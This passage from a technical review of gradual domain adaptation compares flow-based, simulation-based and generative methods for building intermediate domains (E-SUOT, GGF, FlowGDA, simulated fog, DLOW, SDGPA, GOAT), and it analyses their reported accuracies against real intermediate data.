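where $N$ is the number of updates, $\eta$ is the step size, $U$ is the highest speed, $\mu_0$ is the source distribution, $m$ measures how sharply the target's log-density curves, and $C$ is a constant. More updates increase the distance that examples travel but reduce the distance still left to the target. The middle term comes from a theorem about the Langevin algorithm alone, without the classifier term or the rectified flow. That theorem also requires a target density with a single peak. A target with well-separated classes has several, so the bound does not cover the usual case.

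### Avoiding an estimate of the target density

In *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the first author of the GGF paper, argue against estimating the target density at all. They object because a finite sample does not determine a density, and a poor estimate can send examples to places where the target has almost no data. In their illustration, examples transported with a learned optimal transport map ended up closer to real target samples than examples transported with an estimated score.

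The objection applies directly to GGF but less well to Sagawa and Hino's normalizing flow, which moves target examples back toward the source and so estimates the density of the domain on the source side of each step.

The alternative is E-SUOT, short for Entropy-regularized Semi-dual Unbalanced Optimal Transport. Like GGF, it needs only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It starts from a result of 1998, by which a short step along a gradient flow is equivalent to solving an optimisation problem:

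$$p_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{\rho}\ \frac{1}{2\eta} W_2^2(\rho, p_t) + D(\rho, \pi)$$

The next domain is a compromise between staying close to the current domain $p_t$ and resembling the target $\pi$. $D$ is a divergence such as Kullback–Leibler, and a larger $\eta$ allows a longer step. "Unbalanced" means the moved examples do not have to match the target exactly, since $D$ only penalises the mismatch.

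For example, let the current domain and the target both be normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 10. With $\eta = 0.25$, the means of the next three domains are 2, 3.6 and 4.88, because each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance.

The formula still contains the target density, inside $D$. The semi-dual form removes it by introducing a function $w$, which gives every position a reward, and a map $T$, which gives every example a destination:

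$$\sup_w\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_t}\Big[\inf_T\ \frac{1}{2\eta}\|T(x) - x\|^2 - w(T(x))\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[f^*(-w(x))\big]$$

The map moves each example to a nearby point where the reward is high. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, $f^*(-w)$ is $e^{-w-1}$, which penalises low rewards at target examples. The first part of the formula lowers the reward where moved examples land. The reward is therefore high where the target still has more examples than the moved data. Both parts are averages over samples, so training does not require a density function.

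Training $w$ and $T$ against each other is unstable. Suppose a source example is at 0 and the target has equal clusters at −3 and 3, so both destinations are equally good. A tiny change in the reward can send the example from one cluster to the other, which changes the reward again. Chen and colleagues prove that such ties occur even at the optimum.

Their remedy is to add an entropy term, which spreads each example's mass over many destinations. The problem then becomes

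$$\inf_w\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[f^*(-w(x))\big] + \epsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_t}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi} \exp\left(\frac{w(x) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|x - x'\|^2}{\epsilon}\right)\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the entropy term. The map has disappeared, and under standard conditions there is exactly one best $w$. In the example, the two clusters simply get equal weight. For each step of the path, E-SUOT then works as follows:

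1. Train $w$ by ordinary minimisation.
2. Hold $w$ fixed and train $T$ to find high rewards at a low moving cost.
3. Move every example with $T$, and retrain the classifier on the new positions.

An example exactly halfway between two clusters may still go either way when $T$ trains, but its destination no longer affects $w$.

The new formula creates another difficulty, which Chen and colleagues do not discuss. It evaluates $w$ only at target examples, but $T$ then relies on $w$ at every position between source and target. E-SUOT therefore depends on a network's output far from its training data, much as GGF does.

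As in GGF, the moved examples keep their source labels, but E-SUOT has no classifier term to help keep those labels correct. The researchers list this as a limitation because the method assumes that labels do not change along the path.

Their guarantee that the moved data approach the target is also narrow, because it applies when the Wasserstein distance to the target is at most $2\eta$. In the example with means 0 and 10, $\eta$ would have to be at least 5, and the first step would then move the mean from 0 to 8.3. The guarantee therefore covers a path that is close to a single jump.

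### What the E-SUOT ablations found

The ablations support the change in training method. On Portraits, accuracy is 71.2% without adaptation, 74.8% when $w$ and $T$ are trained against each other, and 86.4% with the full method. On rotated digits, training $w$ and $T$ against each other is unstable and gives lower accuracy than no adaptation.

Chen and colleagues also tested barycentric projection, which first estimates a transport plan and then sends each example to the weighted average of its destinations. It reaches 83.9% on Portraits, so the learned map adds only 2.5 points there. On the digits, its accuracy is lower than the full method's by a relative 13% at 45 degrees and 25% at 60 degrees. One likely reason is that averaging can put examples between classes. If the plan sends half of an example's mass to a cluster at −3 and half to one at 3, the example lands at 0, where the target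 has no data.

In some cases, the choice of divergence matters as much as the training method. Replacing Kullback–Leibler with any of three alternatives lowers accuracy to between 79.8% and 81.2% on Portraits, and from 72.1% to about 60% on digits at 45 degrees. The paper gives no theoretical reason for such a large difference.

None of these ablations uses an estimated density in the same pipeline, so they don't test the original objection. E-SUOT does better than GGF on all three tasks in the paper's comparison. But the researchers' run of GGF gets 83.4% on Portraits, below the 86.2% Zhuang and colleagues reported, so the comparison is weak evidence against estimating densities.

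### Results on Office-Home

Office-Home has no natural intermediate images. On this dataset, both methods move image features rather than the images themselves, using features from a network already trained on the source or adapted to the target. The table gives average accuracy over the 12 pairs of styles. ResNet-50 is an ordinary image network trained on source images, and the other four rows use direct adaptation methods.

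| Starting features | GGF: before → after | E-SUOT: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 62.4 → 64.9 | not tested |
| MSTN | 67.4 → 71.3 | 65.7 → 71.0 |
| RSDA | 70.9 → 73.1 | 70.9 → 73.3 |
| FixBi | not tested | 72.7 → 73.4 |
| CoVi | 73.1 → 73.6 | 73.1 → 73.5 |

Both flows raise accuracy by several points on features from MSTN, but by only about half a point on features from CoVi, the mixing method that searches for the most uncertain ratio. Most of the final accuracy therefore comes from the earlier adaptation. A flow on plain ResNet-50 features reaches 64.9%, well below CoVi without a flow.

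E-SUOT averages 73.5%, but it does better than CoVi on seven pairs and worse on five. The largest gain is 3.1 points, from art to clip art, and the largest loss is 2.3 points, from clip art to product pictures. In the same tests, five other gradual methods, including GGF, average between 72.7% and 72.9%, and all five match E-SUOT's 67.6% from clip art to art. Because these results are so similar, the starting features seem to matter much more than the method that moves them.

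E-SUOT does not depend on compressing the features first. Its accuracy changed little when Chen and colleagues varied the number of dimensions from 4 to the original 256.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested GGF on VisDA-2017, where the source is computer-rendered images and the target is photographs. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from the "person" class, which went from 44.8% to 70.0%, while accuracy fell slightly on five of the other 11 classes.

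### Matching a flow to a sequence of domains

The flow method of Huang and colleagues, FlowGDA, needs real, ordered intermediate domains, as well as labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It learns how features move from each domain to the next, using flow matching. Let $z_l$ be the features of an example from the current domain and $z_r$ those of an example from the next one. Flow matching places a point on the line between them, $z_t = (1-t)z_l + t z_r$, and trains a velocity $u$ to minimise

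$$\mathbb{E}\, \big\| u(z_t, t) - (z_r - z_l) \big\|^2$$

This is ordinary regression. It doesn't require solving the differential equation, which is the computationally heavy part of the normalizing flow, or training two networks against each other, as in the unstable version of E-SUOT.

Because the loss is a squared error, the best velocity at each point is the average velocity of all the lines that pass through it. Suppose the current domain has examples at 0 and 4, the next has examples at 5 and 9, and the pairing is random. The line from 0 to 9 and the line from 4 to 5 cross at 4.5 when $t = 0.5$. Their velocities are 9 and 1, so the network learns 5 there. A velocity of 5 also carries 0 to 5 and 4 to 9, so averaging can give a sensible velocity even when the individual pairs are poor.

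FlowGDA also gives the network the destination example $z_r$ and the positions of both domains in the sequence. Before $t = 1$, the displacement is then $(z_r - z_t)/(1-t)$, so the network can compute it from its inputs. In the example, a network at 4.5 with destination 9 can compute the velocity as $(9 - 4.5)/0.5 = 9$ without having learned anything about the domains. The pairing then determines where an example goes, rather than the flow. The paper's theory analyses the simpler velocity, which does not take the destination as an input.

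To use the source labels, a second velocity moves labelled source features a fraction $p$ of the way to the current domain, and a loss penalises the original source classifier's errors on the moved features. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the features move farther and must still be classified correctly. For each pair of domains, training alternates between updating the velocities and updating the encoder, with the other frozen each time.

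The source classifier in this loss never changes, unlike the one in GGF. In the toy case where class A moves from 0 to 5, the loss would penalise the correct move if the boundary stayed fixed at 2. FlowGDA can avoid this penalty only by changing the encoder so that the old classifier still assigns later examples of class A to that class.

Huang and colleagues removed one component at a time. The figures are percentages of target examples classified correctly.

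| Version | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 97.0 | 99.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |
| No loss on source labels | 95.0 | 97.6 | 84.8 | 73.3 |
| No flow from the source | 95.5 | 98.0 | 85.6 | 73.6 |
| Velocity without destination or domain positions | 95.8 | 98.2 | 85.7 | 74.2 |
| Velocities and encoder trained together | 96.3 | 98.6 | 86.5 | 74.9 |

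Removing the loss on source labels lowers accuracy the most on every data set, but always by less than 3 points. Using the simpler velocity lowers accuracy by 1.0 to 1.9 points, so the extra inputs help a little, even though they make the regression easier to solve without learning about the domains. The table has no error margins, so the smallest differences may be noise.

Another test, on Portraits and Cover Type, disabled the flow for part of the sequence. Skipping the early pairs of domains did more harm than skipping the late ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that early errors carry over into every later step.

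On all four data sets, removing any single component of the method costs less accuracy than removing the real intermediate domains.

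## Can the steps be simulated or drawn when the cause of the shift is known?

Flows and mixing infer the course of a shift from samples, but sometimes a person already knows what changes. Fog, for example, fades a street scene according to a simple optical formula. Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues (2019), in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, use it to make intermediate pictures:

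$$I(x) = R(x)\, t(x) + L\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta\, \ell(x)}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the colour of pixel $x$ in clear weather, $L$ is the colour of the fog, $\ell(x)$ is the distance to the object in metres, and $t(x)$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The density of the fog is set by $\beta$. Visibility is about $3/\beta$ metres, or 600 metres at $\beta = 0.005$ and 300 metres at $\beta = 0.01$.

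Averaging a foggy picture with a clear one of the same street makes distant objects clearer than they would be in thinner fog. At $\beta = 0.01$, a building 500 metres away keeps less than 1% of its contrast. Halving the fog's density raises this to only 8%, while averaging the pictures raises it to about 50%. The simulator produces the correct contrast because it uses the formula and the distance to each object, neither of which is in the source and target pictures.

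Fog also leaves every object where it was, so the human labels of the clear picture still apply. That removes the main danger of gradual self-training, but it makes the intermediate steps harder to justify. They are useful mainly because simulated target pictures are imperfect. If a simulator could produce perfect ones with correct labels, training on those would be enough.

### Fog of rising density

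Dai and colleagues work on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. Their source is Cityscapes, a labelled set of clear-weather street photographs. The target is dense fog around Zurich, where they took 3,808 foggy photographs and labelled 40 of the densest for testing. The two-step version of their method runs as follows:

1. Add simulated fog of several densities to Cityscapes, and train a network to estimate $\beta$ from a picture.
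2. Rank the real foggy photographs with this network.
3. Train the segmentation model on light simulated fog, using the human labels.
4. Pseudo-label the real photographs that have light fog.
5. Train on these photographs together with dense simulated fog, which still has human labels.

The simulator therefore also helps sort real data. When people judged which of two real photographs was foggier, the network's ranking matched their answers 89% of the time, though the comparison excluded close cases.

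The scores below are mean intersection over union (mIoU), averaged over classes. The score for a class is the number of pixels that both the model and the human label assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it.

| Further training of the clear-weather model | mIoU in dense fog |
| --- | --- |
| None | 34.6 |
| Dense simulated fog | 36.3 |
| Real light fog with pseudo-labels | 38.9 |
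| Two steps, simulated and real fog | 42.9 |
| Three steps, simulated and real fog | 43.7 |
| Three steps, with the real fog thickened | 46.8 |

Simulated fog alone adds less than 2 points. The formula assumes that fog is equally dense everywhere, while real fog is patchy, and Dai and colleagues say the mismatch grows with density. Real light fog has the right structure but the wrong density, so the two kinds of data complement each other. No run in this comparison used simulated fog of rising density without real photographs, so the comparison can't show how much the graded simulation contributes by itself.

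The last row uses a second simulation, which thickens real fog. If 60% of the scene's light reaches the camera and the target is 40%, the new picture is two thirds the old photograph and one third plain fog colour. Near and far objects fade by the same amount because their distances are unknown, but the real fog's pattern is kept. Thickening adds 3.1 points on this test set, compared with 0.8 for the third step. On another test set, of only 21 pictures, the third step adds more than thickening.

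*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) also concludes that simulated fog alone does not close the gap to real fog. Pre-training on simulated fog before training on real fog raised average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, by up to 1.2 points over training on real fog alone. A set with mixed fog densities performed as well as a single-density set a third larger.

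Simulated fog can also be much denser. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) uses four values of $\beta$ from 0.03 to 0.12, which would correspond to visibility from 100 down to 25 metres by the formula above. In *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving data set, training the detector on foggy images worked better at every density than removing the fog from the images and leaving the detector unchanged, and the gap widened as the fog thickened.

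### Learning the change from two sets of pictures

Nobody can write a formula for the difference between a video game and a real street, so *DLOW* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2018) learns it from the two sets of pictures. The method builds on CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate pictures in opposite directions and don't need matched pairs for training. One network makes game frames look like photographs, while a discriminator is trained to distinguish the results from real photographs. The other network is trained to recover the original frame, which discourages changes to the frame's content.

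DLOW adds a setting $z$ between 0 (source) and 1 (target), and trains the translation to minimise

$$(1-z)\, D(\text{source}, \text{translated}) + z\, D(\text{target}, \text{translated})$$

where $D$ measures how different two sets of pictures are. A person chooses the degree of change, but the networks determine what changes.

The formula does not guarantee even steps. If the source is at 0, the target is at 10, $z$ is 0.3 and $D$ is ordinary distance, the total at position $a$ is $3 + 0.4a$. This is smallest at 0, so the pictures would stay at the source. With squared distance, the total is smallest at 3, as intended. DLOW's discriminators estimate a different measure from either of these, so the evidence for gradual change is the pictures, whose style shifts smoothly as $z$ rises.

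Each translated frame keeps the labels of its original. A segmentation model trained on the untranslated game frames scored 36.6% mIoU on Cityscapes. Fully translating every frame raised this to 40.7%, and giving each frame a random $z$ raised it to 42.3%. Intermediate degrees of translation therefore account for 1.6 of the 5.7 points gained. But the model trained on all degrees together, so this result supports training on varied degrees rather than moving through them gradually.

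*Progressive Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (Hsu, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests a sequence with a single intermediate domain, made up of fully translated source pictures. These look like the target but still show the source's streets and cars. *Cross-Domain Weakly-Supervised Object Detection through Progressive Domain Adaptation* (2018) had already trained a detector on such pictures, using the original annotations. Hsu and colleagues first align the detector's features between the source and translated pictures, then between the translated pictures and the target. The table gives average precision, and its first row covers only cars.

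| Shift | Direct adaptation | Translated pictures added to the source | Two stages | Trained on target labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI to Cityscapes (different cameras and places) | 38.2 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 55.8 |
| Cityscapes to simulated fog | 26.9 | 36.1 | 36.9 | 39.2 |
| Cityscapes to BDD100k (larger and more varied) | 21.2 | 23.7 | 24.3 | 43.3 |

Using two stages adds 3.3 points in the first row and less than 1 in the others. About half of the 3.3 points comes from giving less weight to poor translations, because some cars almost disappear into the background in translation while their labels remain. These gains are uncertain. When Hsu and colleagues gave all translated pictures the same weight, precision was 39.8 at a weight of 0.8, 42.8 at 0.9, 41.1 at 1.1 and 42.6 at 1.2, which looks more like noise than a trend.

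The fog row is unusually favourable because the target is the source photographs with simulated fog, so the translation only has to reproduce the fog. In the BDD100k row, 19 points of the gap remain. Translation changes the look of a street but not its layout or the mix of objects in it. *D2DF2WOD* (2022) reports the same limits and adds that translated objects still look different from real ones. Its method finishes by training on pseudo-labelled target pictures.

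### Describing the shift in words

*Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* needs no target pictures. A person describes the shift in a prompt, such as "Make it rain", and a diffusion model edits the source pictures. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and this one was trained to follow editing instructions.

The method, SDGPA, makes the intermediate domain by editing one randomly placed patch of each source image. It makes the synthetic target by dividing each image into patches, editing them all and rejoining them. The first training stage uses source and partly edited images, and the second uses partly edited and fully edited ones. The edited images keep their source labels. The figures are mIoU on real target images, except in the last row, which uses game frames.

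| Shift | Source pictures only | Source and fully edited pictures | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day to night | 20.7 | 24.1 | 26.9 |
| Clear to snow | 40.8 | 47.5 | 47.4 |
| Clear to rain | 39.4 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Clear to fog | 54.5 | 58.2 | 58.8 |
| Photographs to video game | 40.1 | 42.3 | 43.4 |

The edited targets provide most of the gain in every row. The intermediate domain adds 1 to 3 points for night, rain and the game, and little or nothing for snow and fog.

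A part-edited picture has full rain in one area and none elsewhere, rather than light rain throughout. Such pictures may help mainly by adding variety. Training on source, part-edited and fully edited pictures in strict sequence scored 46.0% on rain, about the same as using no intermediate domain. Training on all three kinds at once scored 46.4%. SDGPA's overlapping stages did better than both, probably because they keep some unedited, correctly labelled pictures in training throughout.

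The labels stay correct only if the edit leaves objects unchanged. SDGPA edits small patches because the diffusion model preserves their layout better than it preserves the layout of a whole street scene, but the model still alters or blurs some objects. In one run on snow, the score for bicycles fell from 41.5% without adaptation to 34.0%, and for riders from 2.8% to 0.2%, although the average over all classes rose. *IELDG* (2025) also warns that generated pictures that do not match their labels can make a model worse.

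A short prompt also leaves out much of what changes. For night, the prompt was "Make it evening", and SDGPA scored 26.9%, against 30.3% for DAFormer, an adaptation method that trains on real night photographs. DAFormer also did better on the video game, but SDGPA did better on snow and on rain, where it led by 7.6 points.

### Do newer generators make graded steps?

Most recent diffusion methods generate images directly in the target style, without intermediate domains. *A Framework for Low-Effort Training Data Generation for Urban Semantic Segmentation* (2025) turns labelled synthetic street images into realistic ones and beats other translation methods by up to 8 points. *Revisiting Diffusion Fine-Tuning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes its generated images as a bridge between source and target, but they are also in the target style and don't form a series of steps.

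Some existing tools can produce graded steps. *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) is an image editor with a continuous strength setting. Its developers made the training data by producing a full-strength edit, morphing the original into it, and discarding faulty results. The editor could in principle supply the light rain that SDGPA lacks. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) combines an editor with a simulator. A diffusion model changes the sky and the general look of the scene, and a physics-based overlay draws the rain or snow. The heavy-rain image differs from the light-rain image only in having a denser overlay, so the diffusion model cannot alter the objects between the two.

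Generated conditions do not always combine well. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), adding real photographs of fog, rain, night and snow together gave the best result in each condition, but combining all the generated conditions was not the best choice. *RealWeather* (2026) tries to capture what handmade simulations miss by learning weather effects from real videos of bad weather. It learns to turn artificially cleared versions of these videos back into the originals, so its training targets are real images.

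### A chain of engineering structures

A classifier trained to detect damage from one structure's vibrations may fail on another structure. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* builds a chain of simulated structures between the two. An engineer chooses which dimensions or materials to vary, and a finite-element model divides each version into small pieces to calculate how it vibrates.

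In the first test, a bridge with one central support gradually gains a second. One number $\alpha$ controls the new support's position, stiffness and mass. Some intermediate bridges could not physically exist, such as one with a half-solid support, but their vibrations can still be computed. Accuracy was 46.8% with no intermediate bridges and 100% with all 16. Three gave 98.8%, but the researchers chose those three using the target labels.

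The second test starts from a real aluminium model of a bridge and ends at a real model of an "aeroplane", made by adding a fuselage and moving the middle support. Between them are 500 simulated structures with fuselages of increasing length. Separately at each of seven sensors, the classifier has to distinguish a healthy structure from one with a slot cut in the deck or a column.

| Simulated structures used | Accuracy at sensor 1 | Accuracy at the other six |
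| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.6 | 61.1 to 67.2 |
| Four | 35.7 | 100 at all six |
| The same four and number 251 | 35.7 | 35.7 to 52.3 |
| Nine, chosen for sensor 1 | 87.9 | 100 at five, 38.4 at one |
| All 500 | 100 | 100 at all six |

Adding structure 251 makes each step shorter or leaves it unchanged, as measured by the structures' dimensions, but it ruins the transfer. Near that structure, small changes in shape change the vibrations abruptly. A badly placed structure is worse than none here, whereas Huang and colleagues found that even a badly placed intermediate rotation was better than none. The researchers located the difficult region without damage labels by checking how far the main direction of variation in the data turned between neighbouring structures. The transfer can skip this region with four well-chosen structures, or pass through it with 500, which are close enough together.

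The simulator could have supplied correct labels, because the engineers put the damage into each model themselves. The study instead passes pseudo-labels along the chain and keeps true labels for only 20% of the healthy examples. This is a fair test of gradual transfer, but the study doesn't compare it with the simpler option of training on the final simulated aeroplane with its known damage labels. The perfect scores also come from fairly uniform data, since each recording appears ten times with different added noise.

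The researchers excluded an eighth sensor, next to a support, because the simulation matched the real bridge poorly there. The real supports were bolted to the deck, but the simulated ones were rigidly fixed. At this sensor, measurements of the damaged deck had a similarity of only 0.45 to the simulated ones, compared with at least 0.90 at the other sensors. The researchers found the mismatch by comparing real and simulated bridges with the same known damage. This check would not be possible for a target with no damage labels.

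## How do synthetic steps compare with naturally gradual data?

The clearest comparison keeps the source, target and adaptation method fixed and changes only the intermediate domains. He et al. did this when they tested GOAT, which generates domains along optimal transport paths. On each of four data sets, they gave gradual self-training zero to four real intermediate domains, then inserted zero to four generated domains between each pair of consecutive domains. They ran each combination five times.

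The table gives target accuracy for three of these combinations. The second row is the best result from one, two, three or four generated domains.

| Intermediate domains | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (direct adaptation) | 50.3 | 40.5 | 73.3 | 63.0 |
| Generated only | 48.5 | 79.1 | 74.2 | 66.5 |
| Four real | 75.5 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 67.7 |
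| Share of the real gain recovered | −7% | 105% | 10% | 74% |

The last row shows the gain from generated domains as a fraction of the gain from real ones. On Portraits, generated domains add 0.9 points to direct adaptation and real ones add 8.7, so generated domains recover about a tenth of the gain from real ones.

The shares differ too much for an average to be useful. Color-Shift MNIST is close to an ideal case for synthesis, because shifting the images halfway toward the target produces exactly the real halfway domain. GOAT interpolates network features instead of pixels, but its generated data probably differ little from the real data on this dataset.

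The 74% share on Cover Type is very uncertain because real domains add only 4.7 points there, and each accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points. The true share could be close to zero or well above 100%. But on Portraits, real domains beat generated ones by 7.8 points, far more than the uncertainty in the accuracies could explain.

### How fair is the comparison?

Taking the best of four settings favours synthesis, because nobody could identify the best one without target labels. But the effect on these shares is small. If the number of generated domains is fixed at four, to match the four real ones, only the Rotated MNIST figure changes, from −7% to −11%.

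Someone would still have to choose the number of generated domains. On Color-Shift MNIST with no real intermediate domains, accuracy rises from 54.4% with one generated domain to 79.1% with four, so a poor choice can lower accuracy by about 25 points. He et al. suggest choosing the number by accuracy on target examples that have confident pseudo-labels. They consider this tuning generally unnecessary, which seems too optimistic for this case.

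Real domains have the advantage of adding new data, whereas GOAT only recombines examples from the two ends. Each of the seven intermediate domains in Portraits holds 2,000 photographs, so using four adds 8,000. Using four of the ten in Cover Type adds 160,000 examples, three times as many as the source contains. Some of the benefit of real domains may therefore come from having more data, whether or not those data lie on the right path. This is plausible on Portraits, where Chen and Chao got about two thirds of the gain from photographs in random order.

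The real intermediate domains also help train GOAT's encoder. Without them, the encoder has to adapt from source to target in one step. On Rotated MNIST, direct adaptation is correct only half the time, so the encoder learns from many wrong pseudo-labels. GOAT's poor result without real intermediate domains may therefore be due as much to bad features as to bad interpolation.

The grid also allows a comparison with the number of self-training rounds held constant. The three intermediate domains can be all real, all generated, or one real domain between two generated ones.

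| Three intermediate domains | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All real | 66.3 | 73.9 | 80.7 | 66.9 |
| One real, two generated | 55.2 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 68.5 |
| All generated | 48.2 | 75.7 | 73.6 | 66.2 |

Replacing real domains with generated ones lowers accuracy by 18 points on Rotated MNIST and by 7 on Portraits. The mixed sequence falls in between on both. On the other two data sets, the differences are within the confidence intervals. These results agree with the first table and don't depend on picking the best setting.

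*Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* has a toy example of the same contrast using the two-moon data set, in which each class forms a crescent and the two crescents interlock. The target is the source rotated by 90 degrees. Many positions that belong to one class in the source belong to the other in the target, so no single classifier can do well on both domains.

A small network trained on the source classifies about 50% of the target correctly. Self-training through the real intermediate rotations adds about 40 points. GIFT, which mixes source and target features, adds about 20, roughly half of that gain, whereas GOAT recovers none of it on rotated digits. These are round figures from one demonstration, and the two methods pair examples differently, so the contrast between them is weak evidence about either.

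### Generated steps between real ones

Generated domains can be much more useful between real domains than in place of them. On Rotated MNIST with four real domains, adding three generated domains in each gap raises accuracy from 75.5% to 86.4%. The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy changes when generated domains are added, again using the best of the four settings.

| Real domains already present | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
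| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1.8 | +38.6 | +0.9 | +3.5 |
| One | +0.8 | +31.1 | +2.3 | +3.2 |
| Two | +8.7 | +22.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Three | +8.1 | +16.8 | +1.6 | +3.0 |
| Four | +10.9 | +14.4 | +1.6 | +2.0 |

On Rotated MNIST, the generated domains only start to help once two real domains divide the 45-degree rotation into 15-degree gaps. Straight-line interpolation works better over short arcs than over long ones. He and colleagues say that GOAT improves on gradual self-training in every case except the one with no real domains. But with one real domain, three of the four settings also score slightly below gradual self-training alone.

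Color-Shift MNIST shows the opposite trend, with generated domains helping less as more real intermediate domains become available. Straight-line interpolation already follows the shift in this dataset, so generated domains can replace real ones.

The gains on the two natural data sets are small at every level, and many are within the confidence intervals. Still, the Portraits results follow a simple pattern. Generated domains are worth about as much as one more real domain, however many are already present:

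| Real domains | Accuracy with generated domains | Accuracy with one more real domain instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| One | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Two | 79.9 | 80.7 |
| Three | 82.3 | 82.0 |

This comparison slightly favors the generated domains, because their column again uses the best setting. It also means that synthesis cannot make up for a sequence that is mostly missing. Someone with no dated photographs would gain about 1 point from generated domains, but almost 9 points from four real ones.

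He and colleagues ran CoVi, which mixes source and target images, on the three image data sets. Its accuracy also depends on having real intermediate domains. Without any, CoVi scores 48.4% on Rotated MNIST, 40.0% on Color-Shift MNIST and 73.7% on Portraits, which is no real improvement on direct adaptation. With four, it scores 80.7%, 90.9% and 83.1%, compared with 75.5%, 77.4% and 82.0% for gradual self-training.

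The choice of generator matters most when the gap between real domains is wide. With no real intermediate domains, GOAT beats CoVi by 39 points on Color-Shift MNIST. With four, it leads by less than half a point on Color-Shift MNIST and by half a point on Portraits, but still by almost 6 points on Rotated MNIST.

### Newer methods and conflicting results

GOAT is no longer the strongest way to build a path from only the source and target domains. In the 2026 paper that introduced E-SUOT, Chen and colleagues compared E-SUOT with ten other treatments on Portraits and on digits rotated by 45 and 60 degrees. Instead of the images, they used the same precomputed embeddings (short lists of numbers) that Zhuang and colleagues had used for GGF in 2024.

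The two papers start from the same data, so their results should roughly agree. Each cell below gives Chen and colleagues' figure first, then Zhuang and colleagues'.

| Method | Portraits | MNIST 45° | MNIST 60° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source classifier | 71.2 / 76.5 | 58.4 / 57.1 | 36.8 / 37.5 |
| Self-training on the target | 77.4 / 77.0 | 58.7 / 60.2 | 39.9 / 39.8 |
| "GST (4)" | 76.1 / 81.5 | 59.2 / 66.5 | 39.9 / 56.9 |
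| GOAT | 74.9 / 83.2 | 65.0 / 61.5 | 37.2 / 46.3 |
| Normalizing flow | 80.0 / 84.6 | 57.6 / 62.6 | 41.8 / 42.2 |
| GGF | 83.4 / 86.2 | 57.7 / 67.7 | 40.8 / 54.2 |
| E-SUOT | 86.4 / – | 72.1 / – | 51.0 / – |

In the 2026 paper's comparison, E-SUOT beats the next best method by 2 points on Portraits and by 7 on each set of digits. But compared with the figures that Zhuang and colleagues report for GGF, E-SUOT is clearly ahead only at 45 degrees. The two methods are level on Portraits, and GGF is 3 points better at 60 degrees.

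GGF scored 10 points lower at 45 degrees and 13 points lower at 60 when Chen and colleagues ran it. With 4,000 target digits, sampling error is about 1.5 points either way, too small to explain these drops. Differences in tuning or training could probably explain them. The 2026 results therefore show that E-SUOT can do well on these tasks, but they don't settle which flow is better.

"GST (4)" stands for gradual self-training with four intermediate domains, so this row should measure the value of natural data. Zhuang and colleagues state that their result used about four real domains. It is unclear which domains Chen and colleagues used. They describe the row as having four intermediate domains but also say they did not use the 14,000 intermediate portraits. That remark may apply only to the methods that generate domains, since Zhuang and colleagues make the same remark about a data set on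 which they report a result with real domains.

The accuracies are a better guide. In the 2024 paper, using the real domains improves accuracy over self-training by 4 to 17 points. In the 2026 paper, "GST (4)" is within 1.3 points of self-training on every task, and it is worse on Portraits. Either the row contains no real intermediate data or the data did not help, so E-SUOT's lead over it is very weak evidence of how synthetic steps compare with natural ones.

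The 2024 paper is therefore the better comparison, and synthetic steps do far better in its results than in GOAT's grid. The table shows how much of the gain from real intermediate domains each method recovers, with self-training on the target as the baseline.

| Method | Portraits | MNIST 45° | MNIST 60° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GOAT | 139% | 20% | 38% |
| Normalizing flow | 170% | 37% | 14% |
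| GGF | 206% | 120% | 84% |

GGF does better partly because its examples keep their human labels, while gradual self-training has to pseudo-label every real domain. The comparison therefore changes the labels as well as the data, and GGF could come out ahead even if its generated examples were less realistic than real ones. Real domains with correct labels might well outperform both.

But labels can't explain the result for GOAT, which also uses pseudo-labels. On Portraits, GOAT recovers 139% of the gain from real intermediate domains in this paper but 10% in the grid from He and colleagues, although both comparisons use the same photographs and about four real domains. The share of the gain that synthesis recovers evidently depends on the features and training as well as the kind of shift.

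### What the embeddings and small samples leave open

The embeddings reduce each image to eight numbers. Zhuang and colleagues made them with a version of UMAP that uses the available labels to keep the classes apart, so part of the classification is done before adaptation begins. Both papers then retrain only a small classifier on those numbers. He and colleagues instead trained a convolutional network on the images. Rankings based on the embeddings may not hold for that network, and are even less likely to hold for a large network that relearns its own features.

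UMAP may also affect real and generated domains differently, because it preserves distances between far-apart groups less reliably, and a path built from the two ends relies on those distances. The embedding could make such a path easier or harder to find, perhaps depending on the data set, and these experiments don't separate that effect from the quality of the method.

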